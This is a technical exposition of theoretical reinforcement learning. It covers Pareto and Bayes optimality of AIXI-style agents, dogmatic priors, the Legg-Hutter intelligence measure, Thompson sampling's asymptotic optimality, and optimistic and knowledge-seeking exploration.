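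Bayes-optimality limits how much a rival policy can gain in some environments by giving up a little in others. If the rival does worse in only one environment, where it loses Δ, its gain in any other environment is at most Δ times the prior weight of the environment where it loses, divided by the weight of the one where it gains. Suppose two environments have complexities of 10 and 20 bits. Under AIXI's weights, a rival that loses 0.5 in the complex environment can gain at most about 0.0005 in the simple one. But if it loses only 0.001 in the simple environment, the bound on its gain in the complex one is about 1, which is no restriction because values never exceed 1. The guarantee therefore protects the agent's performance mainly in environments with high prior weight.

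### From Pareto-optimal policies back to priors

For finite classes there is a converse: if policies can randomize, every Pareto-optimal policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The idea goes back to the complete class theorems that the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. The argument is geometric:

1. Let M have n environments, and represent each policy by a point whose n coordinates are its values in them. In the lever problem, always playing safe is the point (0.5, 0.5), and pulling once and then acting on the result is (1, 0.45).
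2. Let S be the set of all such points. An agent can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, which gives a point between theirs. S therefore contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, which makes it convex.
3. Let v be the point of a Pareto-optimal policy. The points that exceed v in every coordinate form a second convex set, and S contains none of them.
4. A flat surface (a line if n = 2) separates any two convex sets that don't overlap. Here it passes through v, and on it some weighted sum of the coordinates is constant.
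5. None of the weights is negative, because raising a coordinate with a negative weight far enough would lead to the wrong side of the surface. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior, and no point of S has a higher weighted sum than v. The policy is therefore Bayes-optimal for this prior.

In the lever problem, the line through the two points above has weights 1/11 and 10/11. With these weights as its prior, the agent is indifferent between pulling the lever and playing safe.

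If agents cannot randomize, a Pareto-optimal policy may not be Bayes-optimal under any prior. Suppose an agent acts only once and has three arms, which pay 1, 0 and 0.4 in one environment and 0, 1 and 0.4 in another. Neither of the first two arms dominates the third, so the third is Pareto optimal. But it is not the best choice under any prior, because one of the others always has an expected reward of at least 0.5. With randomization, the third arm is no longer Pareto optimal, because choosing between the first two by a fair coin toss gives an expected reward of 0.5 in both environments.

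Some of the weights from this construction may be zero. But if the lifetime is finite, S has finitely many corners, so we can always choose weights that are all positive. For a finite class of environments, an agent that avoids dominated policies therefore behaves as if it had a prior, but the argument gives no reason to prefer one prior to another.

### Axioms that imply a prior

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, derived a prior from conditions on preferences. They considered contracts, which pay a positive or negative amount in each possible outcome, and proposed four axioms for a rational decision maker:

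- Every contract is acceptable, rejectable or both.
- A contract is acceptable exactly when the contract with all signs reversed is rejectable.
- If two contracts are acceptable, so is any sum of nonnegative multiples of them.
- A contract that cannot lose money is acceptable, and a contract that loses money in every outcome is not.

For finitely many outcomes, these axioms imply a unique set of probabilities such that the decision maker accepts every contract with a positive expected payment and rejects every contract with a negative one. The proof again separates two convex sets, this time the acceptable and the rejectable contracts.

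Sunehag and Hutter apply this to agents by treating the environments in M as the outcomes and a policy π as a contract worth V(π, ν) in ν. Preferring one policy to another then means accepting the difference between their contracts. In the lever problem, pulling first instead of always playing safe is the contract (+0.5, −0.05). Suppose an agent rejects this contract but accepts the less favorable (+0.4, −0.06). It then accepts (−0.5, +0.05) by the second axiom and the sum, (−0.1, −0.01), by the third. The sum is negative in both environments, so accepting it violates the fourth axiom.

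A countable class also requires the assumption that the decision on a contract with infinitely many outcomes agrees with the decisions on all sufficiently long finite parts of it. Without this assumption, a decision maker could satisfy the axioms by considering only the long-run average over the list of environments, which gives each environment zero weight.

The axioms allow zero weights even in finite classes, so they don't guarantee Pareto optimality. The first axiom is also demanding, since it requires a decision on every conceivable contract, not just those that correspond to a choice between policies. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that a decision maker with a single task may manage with purely qualitative beliefs.

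The weights also depend on how we measure success. Sunehag and Hutter show that an agent that maximizes expected value also maximizes the expected share of the optimal value, V(π, ν)/V∗(ν), under different weights. In the lever problem, the threshold weight on ν₁ for pulling the lever is 1/11 under expected value and 1/6 under expected share. The two measures can start to lead to different choices once the agent updates its weights.

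### When every policy is Pareto optimal

Adding environments to a class makes it harder for one policy to dominate another, because the dominating policy has to do at least as well in each of them. Leike and Hutter proved that once M contains all computable environments, no policy dominates any other, so every policy is Pareto optimal. For deterministic policies, the proof assumes that π′ dominates π and derives a contradiction:

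1. Since π′ has a higher value in some environment, the two policies must act differently at some point. Let h′ be a shortest history that both can produce and after which they choose different actions.
2. Construct an environment that returns the percepts in h′ whatever the agent does. If the next action is the one that π chooses, all later rewards are 1. After any other action, all later rewards are 0.
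3. Both policies reach h′ in this environment and collect the same rewards on the way. From then on, π receives 1 forever and π′ receives 0 forever, so π′ does not dominate π.

This environment is computable even if π is not, because a program for it only has to store one finite history and one action. Leike later extended the proof to randomized policies, using an action that π takes with higher probability than π′ does.

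We can rescue endless pulling in the lever problem in this way. Let ν₃ be an environment in which the first reward is always 0. If the second action is a pull, every later reward is 1, and otherwise every later reward is 0. At γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | Value in ν₁ | Value in ν₂ | Value in ν₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pull once, then act on the result | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
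| Always pull | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The second policy dominates the third in the class {ν₁, ν₂} but not in {ν₁, ν₂, ν₃}. The size of the advantage in the new environment doesn't matter. If two policies first differ at step 100, π's advantage in the constructed environment is only about 0.00003, but this still prevents π′ from dominating π.

Pareto optimality is trivial even if the class contains only the finite-state POMDPs rather than every computable environment. This is because the constructed environment goes through a fixed list of percepts and then enters one of two permanent states, so it needs only finitely many states. In narrower classes, Pareto optimality can still rule out some policies. For example, in a bandit where each arm always pays the same amount, staying with the better of two known arms dominates returning to the worse one forever.

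Balanced Pareto optimality doesn't become trivial in this way, because it weights environments by the prior. But its importance then depends on whether the prior is reasonable.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter showed that a prior can give every environment in AIXI's class positive weight and still make the agent follow almost any chosen policy. Let π be a computable policy, such as always playing safe, let ξ be a standard mixture for AIXI, and let ε = 0.1.

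1. Define an environment ρ that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, every reward is 0 forever.
2. Because π is computable and ξ is lower semicomputable, ρ belongs to AIXI's class.
3. Form the new mixture ξ′ = (1/2)ρ + (ε/2)ξ. It contains ξ, so it gives every environment in the class a positive weight. The two coefficients add up to 0.55 instead of 1, which the definition of AIXI's prior allows. Only their ratio of 10 to 1 affects the agent's choices.
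4. While the agent follows π, ρ and ξ make identical predictions, so no percept can change this ratio. The posterior weight of ρ is 1/1.1, or about 0.909, after one step and after a million steps.
5. A deviation is worth 0 in ρ and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, in the mixture. Following π is worth V(π, ξ | h). As long as this is above 0.1, the next action of π is the only Bayes-optimal one.

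An agent with this prior and a safe action worth 0.5 never pulls the lever, even if, under ξ, pulling almost certainly gives a reward of 1. Any reward from a single pull would refute ρ, but the agent never tries it. The agent in Orseau's example may explore for a long time before it stops, whereas a dogmatic prior can prevent even the first exploratory action.

The agent abandons π only when it expects very little reward from following it. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π predicts only every third bit correctly, its average reward is 1/3, and a dogmatic prior keeps the agent at this level, although random guessing would do better. An agent that considers only the next reward does not keep following π, because whenever π is about to make a mistake, the agent expects to lose almost no reward by deviating.

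This construction requires a class that contains its own mixture. Leike removed the requirement by giving each environment ν a punishing copy that behaves like ν until the agent deviates from π. The copies together get weight 1−ε and the original environments get ε, so when ε = 0.1, deviating from π has value at most 0.1.

For an agent with a finite lifetime, we can choose ε smaller than the value of π after every history that could occur, so the agent follows π to the end. Every deterministic policy is therefore the only Bayes-optimal behavior for some prior that rules out no environment. With an infinite lifetime, a suitable prior makes the agent follow any computable π for so long that later rewards contribute little to the total value. The agent's value is then within any chosen margin of the value of π in every environment.

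### The indifference prior

A second construction makes the agent indifferent between actions. It uses an alternative definition of AIXI's mixture, as the distribution over percepts that a universal machine produces when its program consists of random bits.

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps. Leike and Hutter modify the machine so that every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. The bits are random and independent, so the agent can't learn to predict the swaps, and the rest of the program receives a random action at every step, whatever the agent does. The percepts in the mixture therefore don't depend on the agent's actions, and all policies have the same value.

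Every policy is then Bayes-optimal, and the agent's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits. It also works only for the chosen lifetime, since an agent that lives longer than m steps has real choices after step m.

Leike constructed a third bad machine for AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI that follows only policies with a formally proven lower bound on their value. At every step, the modified machine searches a little further for a contradiction in arithmetic and would output an impossible value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, so the machine behaves exactly like the original. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the required bound for any policy, and AIXItl has no policy to follow.

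### Legg-Hutter intelligence

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy is the weighted sum of its values,

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V(π, ν),

with the highest weights on simple environments. This sum is V(π, ξ), so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, provided that the agent and the measure use the same prior. Leike points out that having the highest score is equivalent to balanced Pareto optimality.

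Leike and Hutter used the dogmatic prior to show how much an agent's score depends on the match between its prior and the one used in the measure. If the measure uses ξ, there is another universal mixture ξ′ whose Bayes-optimal agent scores as close to the minimum as we like. They construct ξ′ as a dogmatic prior for a computable policy that scores almost as badly as possible.

We can also keep AIXI as it is and change the measure. Suppose AIXI's first action is a. There is an environment in which a leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. For some choices of the measure, even an agent that does nothing scores within ε of the maximum.

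*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turns the definition into a practical test, acknowledges that there is no canonical universal machine and that the choice can greatly affect the results. It predicts that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score well on any machine if they can train on sample environments before the test. This is plausible for an agent that experiments during training. But an agent with a dogmatic prior might follow the policy its prior favors during training too, and then it would not learn what it needs for the test.

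### The search for a natural machine

One could reply that dogmatic and indifference priors come from contrived machines and that a natural machine would avoid them. The choice of machine has only a limited effect on prediction, because changing it changes the complexity of every sequence, and therefore the bound on the number of prediction errors, by at most a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice matters only for short sequences and that we can largely avoid the problem by first giving the predictor a long record of existing knowledge.

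A record of past experiments helps against dogmatic priors only if we already have some reason to give little weight to environments that agree with the record but punish later deviations from π. If the record includes harmless deviations from π, it refutes the environment ρ that punishes them. But we can define another environment that agrees with the whole record and punishes only deviations that come after it, and a dogmatic prior based on this environment is just as effective.

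Attempts to define a natural universal machine have not settled which one to use. Leike and Hutter describe an approach by Markus Müller (2010), which starts from the probability that one universal machine simulates another. This probability is higher when the translation program is shorter. The probabilities define a random walk from machine to machine. A stationary distribution of this walk would give each machine a natural weight, but Müller found that none exists.

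*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the universe itself as the reference machine and defines the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with a fact about physics, but an agent would need to know a lot of physics to use it. The definition also doesn't address how much an agent with the resulting prior would explore.

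Another option is to average over all universal machines instead of choosing one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies this for sequence prediction, with a second prior over the machines. Observed data shift weight toward the machines that predict best. The total excess error over a dataset is less than −log₂ of the initial weight of the machine that generated the data, or about 10 bits if that weight is 1/1000.

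However, Young proved that averaging over machines gives the same set of possible priors as choosing a single machine, so the arbitrary choice of a machine becomes an arbitrary choice of weights. Young considers this a partial answer to the question of natural machines. If some machines are better for induction, the definition of that group cannot allow arbitrary weights over all universal machines, because such weights would make every prior possible again.

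Young's theorem doesn't cover agents, but Young notes that it is closely related to the lemma Leike and Hutter use to build the dogmatic prior. By that lemma, mixing any environment in AIXI's class into a universal mixture gives another universal mixture. A prior can therefore give every environment in the class positive weight and still put a very large weight on ρ.

### Limits on compiler length

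We could instead fix a reference machine and admit only machines that are similar to it. The usual measure of similarity is the length of a compiler, the extra code one machine needs to run another's programs. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short compilers in both directions and calculate upper bounds for their own constructions.

For the indifference prior, the modified machine needs m extra bits to run the original one, so a 100-bit limit on compiler length would exclude this construction for lifetimes of more than 100 steps. For the dogmatic prior, the modified machine needs only −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is 4 bits at ε = 0.1 and 10 bits at ε = 0.001. For the original machine to run the modified one, the compiler has to describe the original machine, π and ε. A simple policy such as "always play safe" adds little to the compiler's length, so a limit might exclude complicated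 dogmas but admit simple ones.

The limit also depends on the reference machine. If that machine favors environments that punish deviation from some policy, nearby machines are likely to do so too. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the requirement only replaces the original choice with the choice of a reference machine.

### Classes without lasting punishments

We can also remove the punishing environments from the class. Leike and Hutter warn that a mixture over environments that respond to actions is generally vulnerable to dogmatic priors if we can choose the weights freely. They give one notable exception, the class of ergodic MDPs with a growing effective horizon, where Hutter's self-optimizing theorem applies for every positive prior.

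The horizon must grow because recovery in an ergodic MDP may take so long that a punishment is effectively permanent. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.1 to the lever giving a reward of 1 on every pull, and probability 0.9 to it sending the agent to a state with reward 0 that it leaves with probability 1/1000 per step. At γ = 0.9, that state is worth less than 0.01, even if the agent receives 1 forever after leaving it. Pulling the lever is therefore worth less than 0.11, so the agent keeps choosing the safe action, which is worth 0.5. Leike notes that a dogmatic prior over ergodic MDPs can prevent an agent from exploring in this way whenever the agent's horizon is bounded.

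When the horizon grows, the same punishment eventually takes up too little of the remaining weight to deter the agent.

This solution assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. If the true environment contains a trap, the agent's willingness to deviate can lead it into the trap, and a prior with a high weight on punishment would have been justified. Leike and Hutter's other remedy, adding exploration to the Bayes-optimal policy, has a similar drawback, because the agent has to take actions that it considers likely to be very harmful or dangerous.

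## Asymptotic optimality and Thompson sampling

A policy is asymptotically optimal for a class M if its loss, V∗(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h), goes to zero for every true environment μ in M, where h is the history the policy produces. This standard doesn't depend on the prior, and in large classes it is much harder to meet than Pareto optimality. Bayes-optimal policies often fail it because they stop exploring. Thompson sampling uses the same posterior differently and meets one version of the standard in every countable class.

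### Three kinds of convergence

The loss depends on chance, so there are several ways in which it can go to zero:

- *Strong* asymptotic optimality means that the loss goes to zero with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality *in mean* means that the expected loss at step t goes to zero. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to the probability of a loss above ε going to zero for every ε.
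- *Weak* asymptotic optimality means that the average loss over the first t steps goes to zero with probability 1.

Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. Consider a bandit with one arm that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0. A policy that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal, because its mistakes become rare. But at γ = 0.9 it loses at least 0.1 in value at each of those steps, so it is not optimal in mean.

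For the opposite case, suppose time is divided into blocks that double in length, and the agent pulls the bad arm throughout block n with probability 1/n, independently of other blocks. The probability of a mistake goes to zero, so the policy is optimal in mean. But the sum of 1/n is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent pulls the bad arm throughout infinitely many blocks, and at the end of each of these blocks the average loss is about 1/2 or more.

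### The impossibility result of 2011

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments, if the discount function is computable. The proof resembles Orseau's argument about AIXI but covers every deterministic policy, Bayesian or not. At γ = 0.9 it goes as follows:

1. Let μ be the environment in which the safe action always pays 0.5 and the lever always pays 0. If a policy π pulled the lever three times in a row infinitely often, its value at the start of each run would be at most 0.5 · 0.9³, or about 0.36. A strongly optimal π therefore makes no such run after some step T.
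2. Let ν be identical to μ up to step T. After that, three pulls in a row unlock the lever, which pays 1 on the third pull and on every later one.
3. The policy produces the same history in ν as in μ, so it never unlocks the lever. Its value in ν is at most 0.5, while pulling forever is worth at least 0.81.

The restriction to deterministic policies is essential. Suppose a policy pulls the lever at each step t independently with probability t^(−1/3). The probability of three pulls in a row starting at step t is about 1/t, so the policy makes infinitely many such runs. Its value in μ still converges to 0.5, because even after two pulls in a row a third is unlikely. The loss depends on what the agent is likely to do next, so a randomized policy can keep exploring even as exploration becomes unlikely at any given step. Later research found randomized agents that are strongly optimal.

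Lattimore and Hutter also proved two negative results about weak optimality, again for deterministic policies. No computable policy is weakly optimal, because a computable environment can run the policy's program and give reward 1 only for actions the policy does not choose. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), no policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. Half of the remaining weight at step t lies in the next t steps, so a thorough experiment that starts at step t lasts until step 2t. Infinitely many such experiments prevent the average loss from going to zero, but an agent that stops making them can miss a better reward.

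With geometric discounting, short experiments can be enough for weak asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter's agent follows the optimal policy for the first environment that fits its history in a list of all deterministic computable environments. At step t, it also starts a burst of about log t random actions with probability 1/t. It explores for only about 100 of its first million steps, but the bursts eventually become long enough to reveal any error that matters.

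### Sampling an environment and committing to it

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extended Thompson sampling from MDPs to any countable class of environments. The agent repeatedly draws an environment from the posterior and follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon.

The fraction ε that defines the effective horizon decreases toward zero over time. With ε = 1/t and γ = 0.9, a phase lasts 66 steps at step 1,000 and 132 steps at step 1,000,000.

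A Bayes-optimal agent averages over environments and then finds one policy for the average. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues point out in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that Thompson sampling instead finds a policy for each environment and averages over the policies.

The agent needs long phases because some discoveries take many steps. Suppose a lever gives a reward only after ten pulls in a row, and the environment in which it does so has posterior weight 0.05. An agent that draws a new environment at every step makes the ten pulls with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion, while one that follows each draw for a whole horizon makes them with probability 0.05 in each phase.

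Ortega and Braun suggested Thompson sampling for general environments in 2010, with a new draw at every step. They proved that its action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy, but only for finite classes and under two strong technical assumptions.

### Why it is optimal in mean

Leike and colleagues proved that the expected loss of Thompson sampling goes to zero for every μ in M. The theorem holds for every countable class, every positive prior and every discount function in use here. The environments may have unlimited memory and traps. The proof has four steps:

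1. **The posterior settles.** Under the mixture, the expected next weight of each environment equals its current weight, so the weights converge with probability 1. The same holds in μ, because ξ gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability. From some time on, a finite set of environments that includes μ therefore holds nearly all of the weight, and each member's weight stays above some positive number c.
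2. **The surviving environments agree on-policy.** By merging of opinions, nearly all of the posterior weight eventually lies on environments that predict almost the same consequences of Thompson sampling's own behavior.
3. **They also agree about each other's optimal policies.** Thompson sampling draws any given survivor with probability at least c. To follow its policy for a full horizon from the middle of a phase, the agent may have to draw it twice in a row, which has probability at least c². If two survivors disagreed by d about the results of that policy, they would disagree by at least c²d about the results of Thompson sampling. With c = 0.1, the disagreement about the optimal policies is at most 100 times the on-policy disagreement, which goes to zero.
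4. **The drawn policy is nearly optimal.** Let ρ be the drawn environment, and write π_μ and π_ρ for the optimal policies in μ and ρ. Then

V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ).

Both approximations follow from step 3, and the inequality holds because π_ρ is optimal in ρ.

Step 3 fails for a Bayes-optimal agent. In the lever problem with p = 0.05, the agent never follows the optimal policy for ν₁, which is the policy on which ν₁ and ν₂ disagree. Even a dogmatic prior can't permanently stop a Thompson sampling agent from exploring, because that agent sometimes draws an environment that doesn't punish deviation.

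The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Leike and colleagues consider concrete rates likely to be impossible for classes this large.

### A case without almost-sure convergence

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In a counterexample by Leike and colleagues, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per step or try a path that takes two moves. Each move gives a reward of 0, as does turning back after the first. In environment ν_k, the path leads to a higher reward from step k on, but in the true environment, ν_∞, it never does.

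Until the agent tries the path after step k, it has no evidence against ν_k, so it keeps a constant chance of drawing ν_k. A failed attempt rules out only the environments whose path should already have opened, so there are always more to test, and the agent sets out infinitely often. After the first move, the best action in ν_∞ is to turn back, but the agent has committed to making the second move. The resulting loss is at least (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.045 at γ = 0.9. The loss therefore doesn't converge to zero in any typical history, although the probability of being on the path at step t goes to zero.

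Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new environment at every step could give strong optimality, but only under strong assumptions about the discount function.

### Recoverability and regret

In general environments, regret compares the agent's undiscounted reward over m steps with that of the best policy instead of the best arm. In a class with traps, no policy can keep regret small in every environment. For example, if the lever may lead into a trap, Thompson sampling eventually pulls it. If the trap is real, regret grows in proportion to m.

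Leike and colleagues therefore assume that μ is *recoverable*. Take one agent that has acted optimally for t−1 steps and another that has followed the worst possible policy, and let both act optimally from then on. The difference between their expected values must go to zero as t grows, whatever the bad policy was. (Ryabko and Hutter's condition of the same name concerns long-run average reward instead.)

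Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount function. Suppose an agent gets reward 1 per step in one room, 0 in another, and 0 for the one step it takes to move between them. At γ = 0.9, an agent in the wrong room can get a value of 0.9 instead of 1, and this difference never shrinks. It does shrink if the effective horizon grows. With a growing horizon, every *weakly communicating* finite-state POMDP is recoverable, where weakly communicating means roughly that the agent can always return to any state that matters in the long run.

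The regret theorem applies to any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling. If μ is recoverable, regret divided by m goes to zero, provided the discount weights are positive, never increase, and give a horizon that grows more slowly than t. Geometric discounting satisfies these conditions but makes recoverability a very strong assumption. The weights 1/t² make the horizon grow in proportion to t, which is too fast. The weights e^(−√t)/√t give an intermediate horizon that grows like √t.

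Without recoverability, even the policy with the highest discounted value can have large regret. Suppose the agent's first action commits it either to a reward of 1 followed by 0.4 forever, or to 0 followed by 0.8 forever. At γ = 0.5 the first option has value 0.7 and the second 0.4, so the optimal agent takes the first and then earns 0.4 less at every later step than it would have with the second.

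### Regret bounds in finite MDPs

Much more precise results are possible in narrower classes. Osband, Russo and Van Roy studied posterior sampling in 2013 for finite MDPs that restart every L steps, with one draw per episode. They proved that its expected regret over m steps is at most of order

L · |S| · √(|A| · m),

apart from logarithmic factors. With ten states, four actions and episodes of 20 steps, this expression is 400,000 for a million steps, or 0.4 per step. For 100 million steps it is 0.04 per step. The growth with √m matches the lower bound mentioned earlier.

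The proof assumes that the true MDP is drawn from the prior. Given the history before each episode, the true MDP then has the same distribution as the MDP that the agent samples, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret in an episode is therefore the expected difference between the reward that the agent's policy would get in the sampled MDP and the reward it gets in the true one. Running this policy gives the agent data that reduce the difference.

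This bound averages over the prior, whereas the theorem for countable classes holds for each environment in M separately. The bound also covers priors over a continuum of MDPs, such as the Dirichlet prior. The proof by Leike and colleagues fails for these priors because it divides by the prior weight of μ, which would be zero.

### What Thompson sampling gives up

Thompson sampling is not Bayes-optimal, since it ignores the value of information. The table shows what this costs in the original lever problem at γ = 0.9:

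| Policy | Value in ν₁ (p = 0.05) | Value in ν₂ (p = 0.05) | Expected value (p = 0.05) | Expected value (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.725 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw at every step | 0.672 | 0.483 | 0.492 | 0.705 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw every 44 steps | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.478 | 0.501 |

At p = 0.5 the agent should pull immediately, but half the time it draws ν₂ and plays safe for a whole phase. Long phases are especially harmful here because an agent that draws ν₁ keeps pulling for 44 steps even after the first pull refutes ν₁. A version that draws again after a refutation would avoid this problem.

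Losses can be much larger with many arms. In an example adapted from Leike and colleagues, a known arm gives a reward of 0.99, and exactly one of 100 other arms gives 1 while the rest give 0. At γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the known arm and has value 0.99. Thompson sampling never draws an environment in which the known arm is best, so it searches the other arms. Even with a new draw at every step, it makes about 50 pulls with zero reward on average, and its value is 0.10. It eventually finds the better arm, but its total reward overtakes that of the Bayes-optimal agent only after about 5,000 steps.

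Thompson sampling can also miss information that is easy to get. If a notice replaces the known arm, and reading it gives no reward but shows which arm is good, then reading it first has a value of 0.9. But reading the notice is not optimal in any single environment, since an agent that knew the environment wouldn't need it. Thompson sampling therefore never reads it and still has a value of 0.10. Leike and colleagues describe a related problem that Lattimore and Szepesvári found in bandits whose arms share parameters, where the most efficient exploration uses arms that the agent already knows to be inferior.

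The expected reward the agent gives up depends on how the prior weight is divided among the environments in the class. AIXI's class contains the mixture ξ itself. If ξ has prior weight 0.99, no percept changes that weight, and the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 99% of its phases. Its expected value is then close to the maximum, and it is still asymptotically optimal in mean.

### Predicting returns instead of environments

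Thompson sampling needs a model of each environment to compute an optimal policy. AIQI, the model-free agent of Kim and Lee, instead keeps a Bayes mixture over *return-predictors*. Each predictor gives a probability distribution over the discounted reward of the next H steps, given the history and the next action. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random.

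The agent learns an action's actual return only H steps later, which complicates updating. AIQI therefore keeps N separate mixtures, with N at least H, and uses them in rotation. Each mixture predicts only every Nth return, so the earlier returns it needs are always available.

Kim and Lee proved that for any ε above zero, suitable settings keep AIQI's loss below or arbitrarily close to ε from some time on, with probability 1. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem allows one random action in 1,000 steps, returns rounded down to 1,000 levels, H = 66 and N = 104. The result depends on two main conditions:

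- The return-predictors must include the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own behavior. This is the same circularity as in Self-AIXI, and reflective oracles again resolve it in theory.
- The discount weights must shrink at least as fast as a geometric sequence, so the theorem doesn't cover growing horizons.

The proof uses random actions much as the proof for Thompson sampling uses random draws. Every short sequence of actions has some positive probability, so predictions that are accurate on-policy must also become accurate for the other short sequences. But with two actions and the settings above, the proof has to cover sequences of 39 actions, and its lower bound on the probability of taking a particular sequence by random exploration is about 10⁻¹²⁹, which is too small for the theorem to give a useful estimate of how long learning takes.

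Kim and Lee also tested a computable version on a simplified poker game, a 4-by-4 grid and rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent. For the same computing time, it earned more reward than an approximation of AIXI that plans by random search. Equal computing time favors an agent that doesn't plan, and the approximation of AIXI can reach optimal performance with far more computation.

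## Optimism and information-seeking exploration

A Thompson sampling agent explores when it happens to draw an environment in which an untested action looks good. An agent can also explore deliberately, either by assuming that the true environment is the most favorable one it has not ruled out or by choosing actions for the information they provide.

### Optimistic agents

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* describes an agent that needs no prior, only a finite class M. If every environment in M is deterministic, the agent works as follows:

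1. Among the environments that agree with the history so far, it finds the one with the highest optimal value.
2. It follows the optimal policy for that environment until a percept contradicts the environment.
3. It removes every environment that the history contradicts and returns to step 1.

In the lever problem, the optimal value is 1 in ν₁ and 1/2 in ν₂, so the optimistic agent pulls the lever at the first step. It would do so however unlikely ν₁ was, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

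Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so there are fewer than |M| of them. From some time on, the agent therefore follows the optimal policy π_ν for an environment ν that no percept ever contradicts. Even if ν is not the true environment, the agent is then optimal, because

V(π_ν, μ) = V(π_ν, ν) = V∗(ν) ≥ V∗(μ).

The first equality holds because μ and ν return the same percepts under π_ν. The inequality holds because μ was also a candidate when the agent chose ν for having the highest optimal value. Unlike a Bayes-optimal agent, which can undervalue an action forever, an optimistic agent can stay wrong forever only about actions that could not improve its result.

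The number of mistakes is also limited. The agent's value is more than ε below the optimum on at most

|M| · ln(1/ε) / (1−γ)

steps. If no contradiction occurs within the effective horizon, the agent receives what ν predicts over that horizon, and its loss is at most ε. Larger losses are possible only in the last stretch before a contradiction. Suppose the dispenser in the earlier 6-by-6 grid gave a reward on every visit, which would make the class deterministic. With 36 possible positions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1,658 steps. It limits how many bad steps there are but not when they happen.

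### Stochastic and infinite classes

In a stochastic class, a wrong environment may never give the history a probability of exactly zero. The agent therefore removes ν when

ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) < z · max_{ν′} ν′(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ),

where z is a threshold between 0 and 1 and the maximum runs over M. It also chooses its favorite environment again at every step, because an environment can lose the highest value without being contradicted.

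Suppose an arm succeeds half of the time, but the agent also considers a success rate of 0.9 possible. Each failure multiplies the relative probability of this wrong hypothesis by 0.2, and each success multiplies it by 1.8. With z = 0.001, the agent needs about 15 pulls on average to remove the hypothesis.

Bad luck can also make the agent remove the true environment μ. Each wrong environment has probability at most z of ever making the history 1/z times as likely as μ does. The agent therefore keeps μ with probability at least 1 − z(|M|−1), which is 96.5% for 36 environments and z = 0.001. If it keeps μ, its loss eventually stays below any chosen ε. A smaller z makes the agent more likely to keep μ but slows down every removal.

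Optimism can fail completely in an infinite class of environments. Suppose an agent chooses at each step between a lever and a safe action that gives reward 0.5. For every k, the class contains an environment νₖ in which the lever gives 0 before step k and 1 from then on. In the true environment, the lever always gives 0. After t failed pulls, νₜ₊₁ is still possible, so the optimistic agent pulls again and receives 0 forever.

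*Compact* classes avoid this problem. For any distance δ > 0, such a class contains a finite set of environments, and every other member is within δ of at least one of them. The distance between two environments is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event, under any policy and after any history. Any two of the environments νₖ are at distance 1, so this infinite class is not compact. In a compact class, the agent in effect faces finitely many groups of similar environments, and it can discard every clearly wrong group in finite time. It also has to retain any environment within a shrinking distance of one it has not ruled out, because some member of a continuous class usually fits the data better than the true one.

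*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* gives MDPs with a fixed number of states as an example of a compact class. This class is compact only under a weaker notion of distance, such as one that covers a fixed number of future steps. Over an unlimited future, coins with a 0.5 and a 0.501 probability of heads are at distance 1, because they can be distinguished with certainty from an infinite sequence of tosses.

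### Knowledge-seeking agents

Optimistic agents share a weakness with Thompson sampling. In the earlier example, where only one of 100 arms gives a reward and a notice identifies it, the optimistic agent also never reads the notice and may pull all 99 bad arms before finding the good one.

Laurent Orseau and colleagues developed *knowledge-seeking agents*, which choose actions for their information instead of their reward. The information gain of a percept e after action a measures how much the posterior changes:

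IG(e | ha) = Σ_ν w(ν | hae) · log₂ [w(ν | hae) / w(ν | h)].

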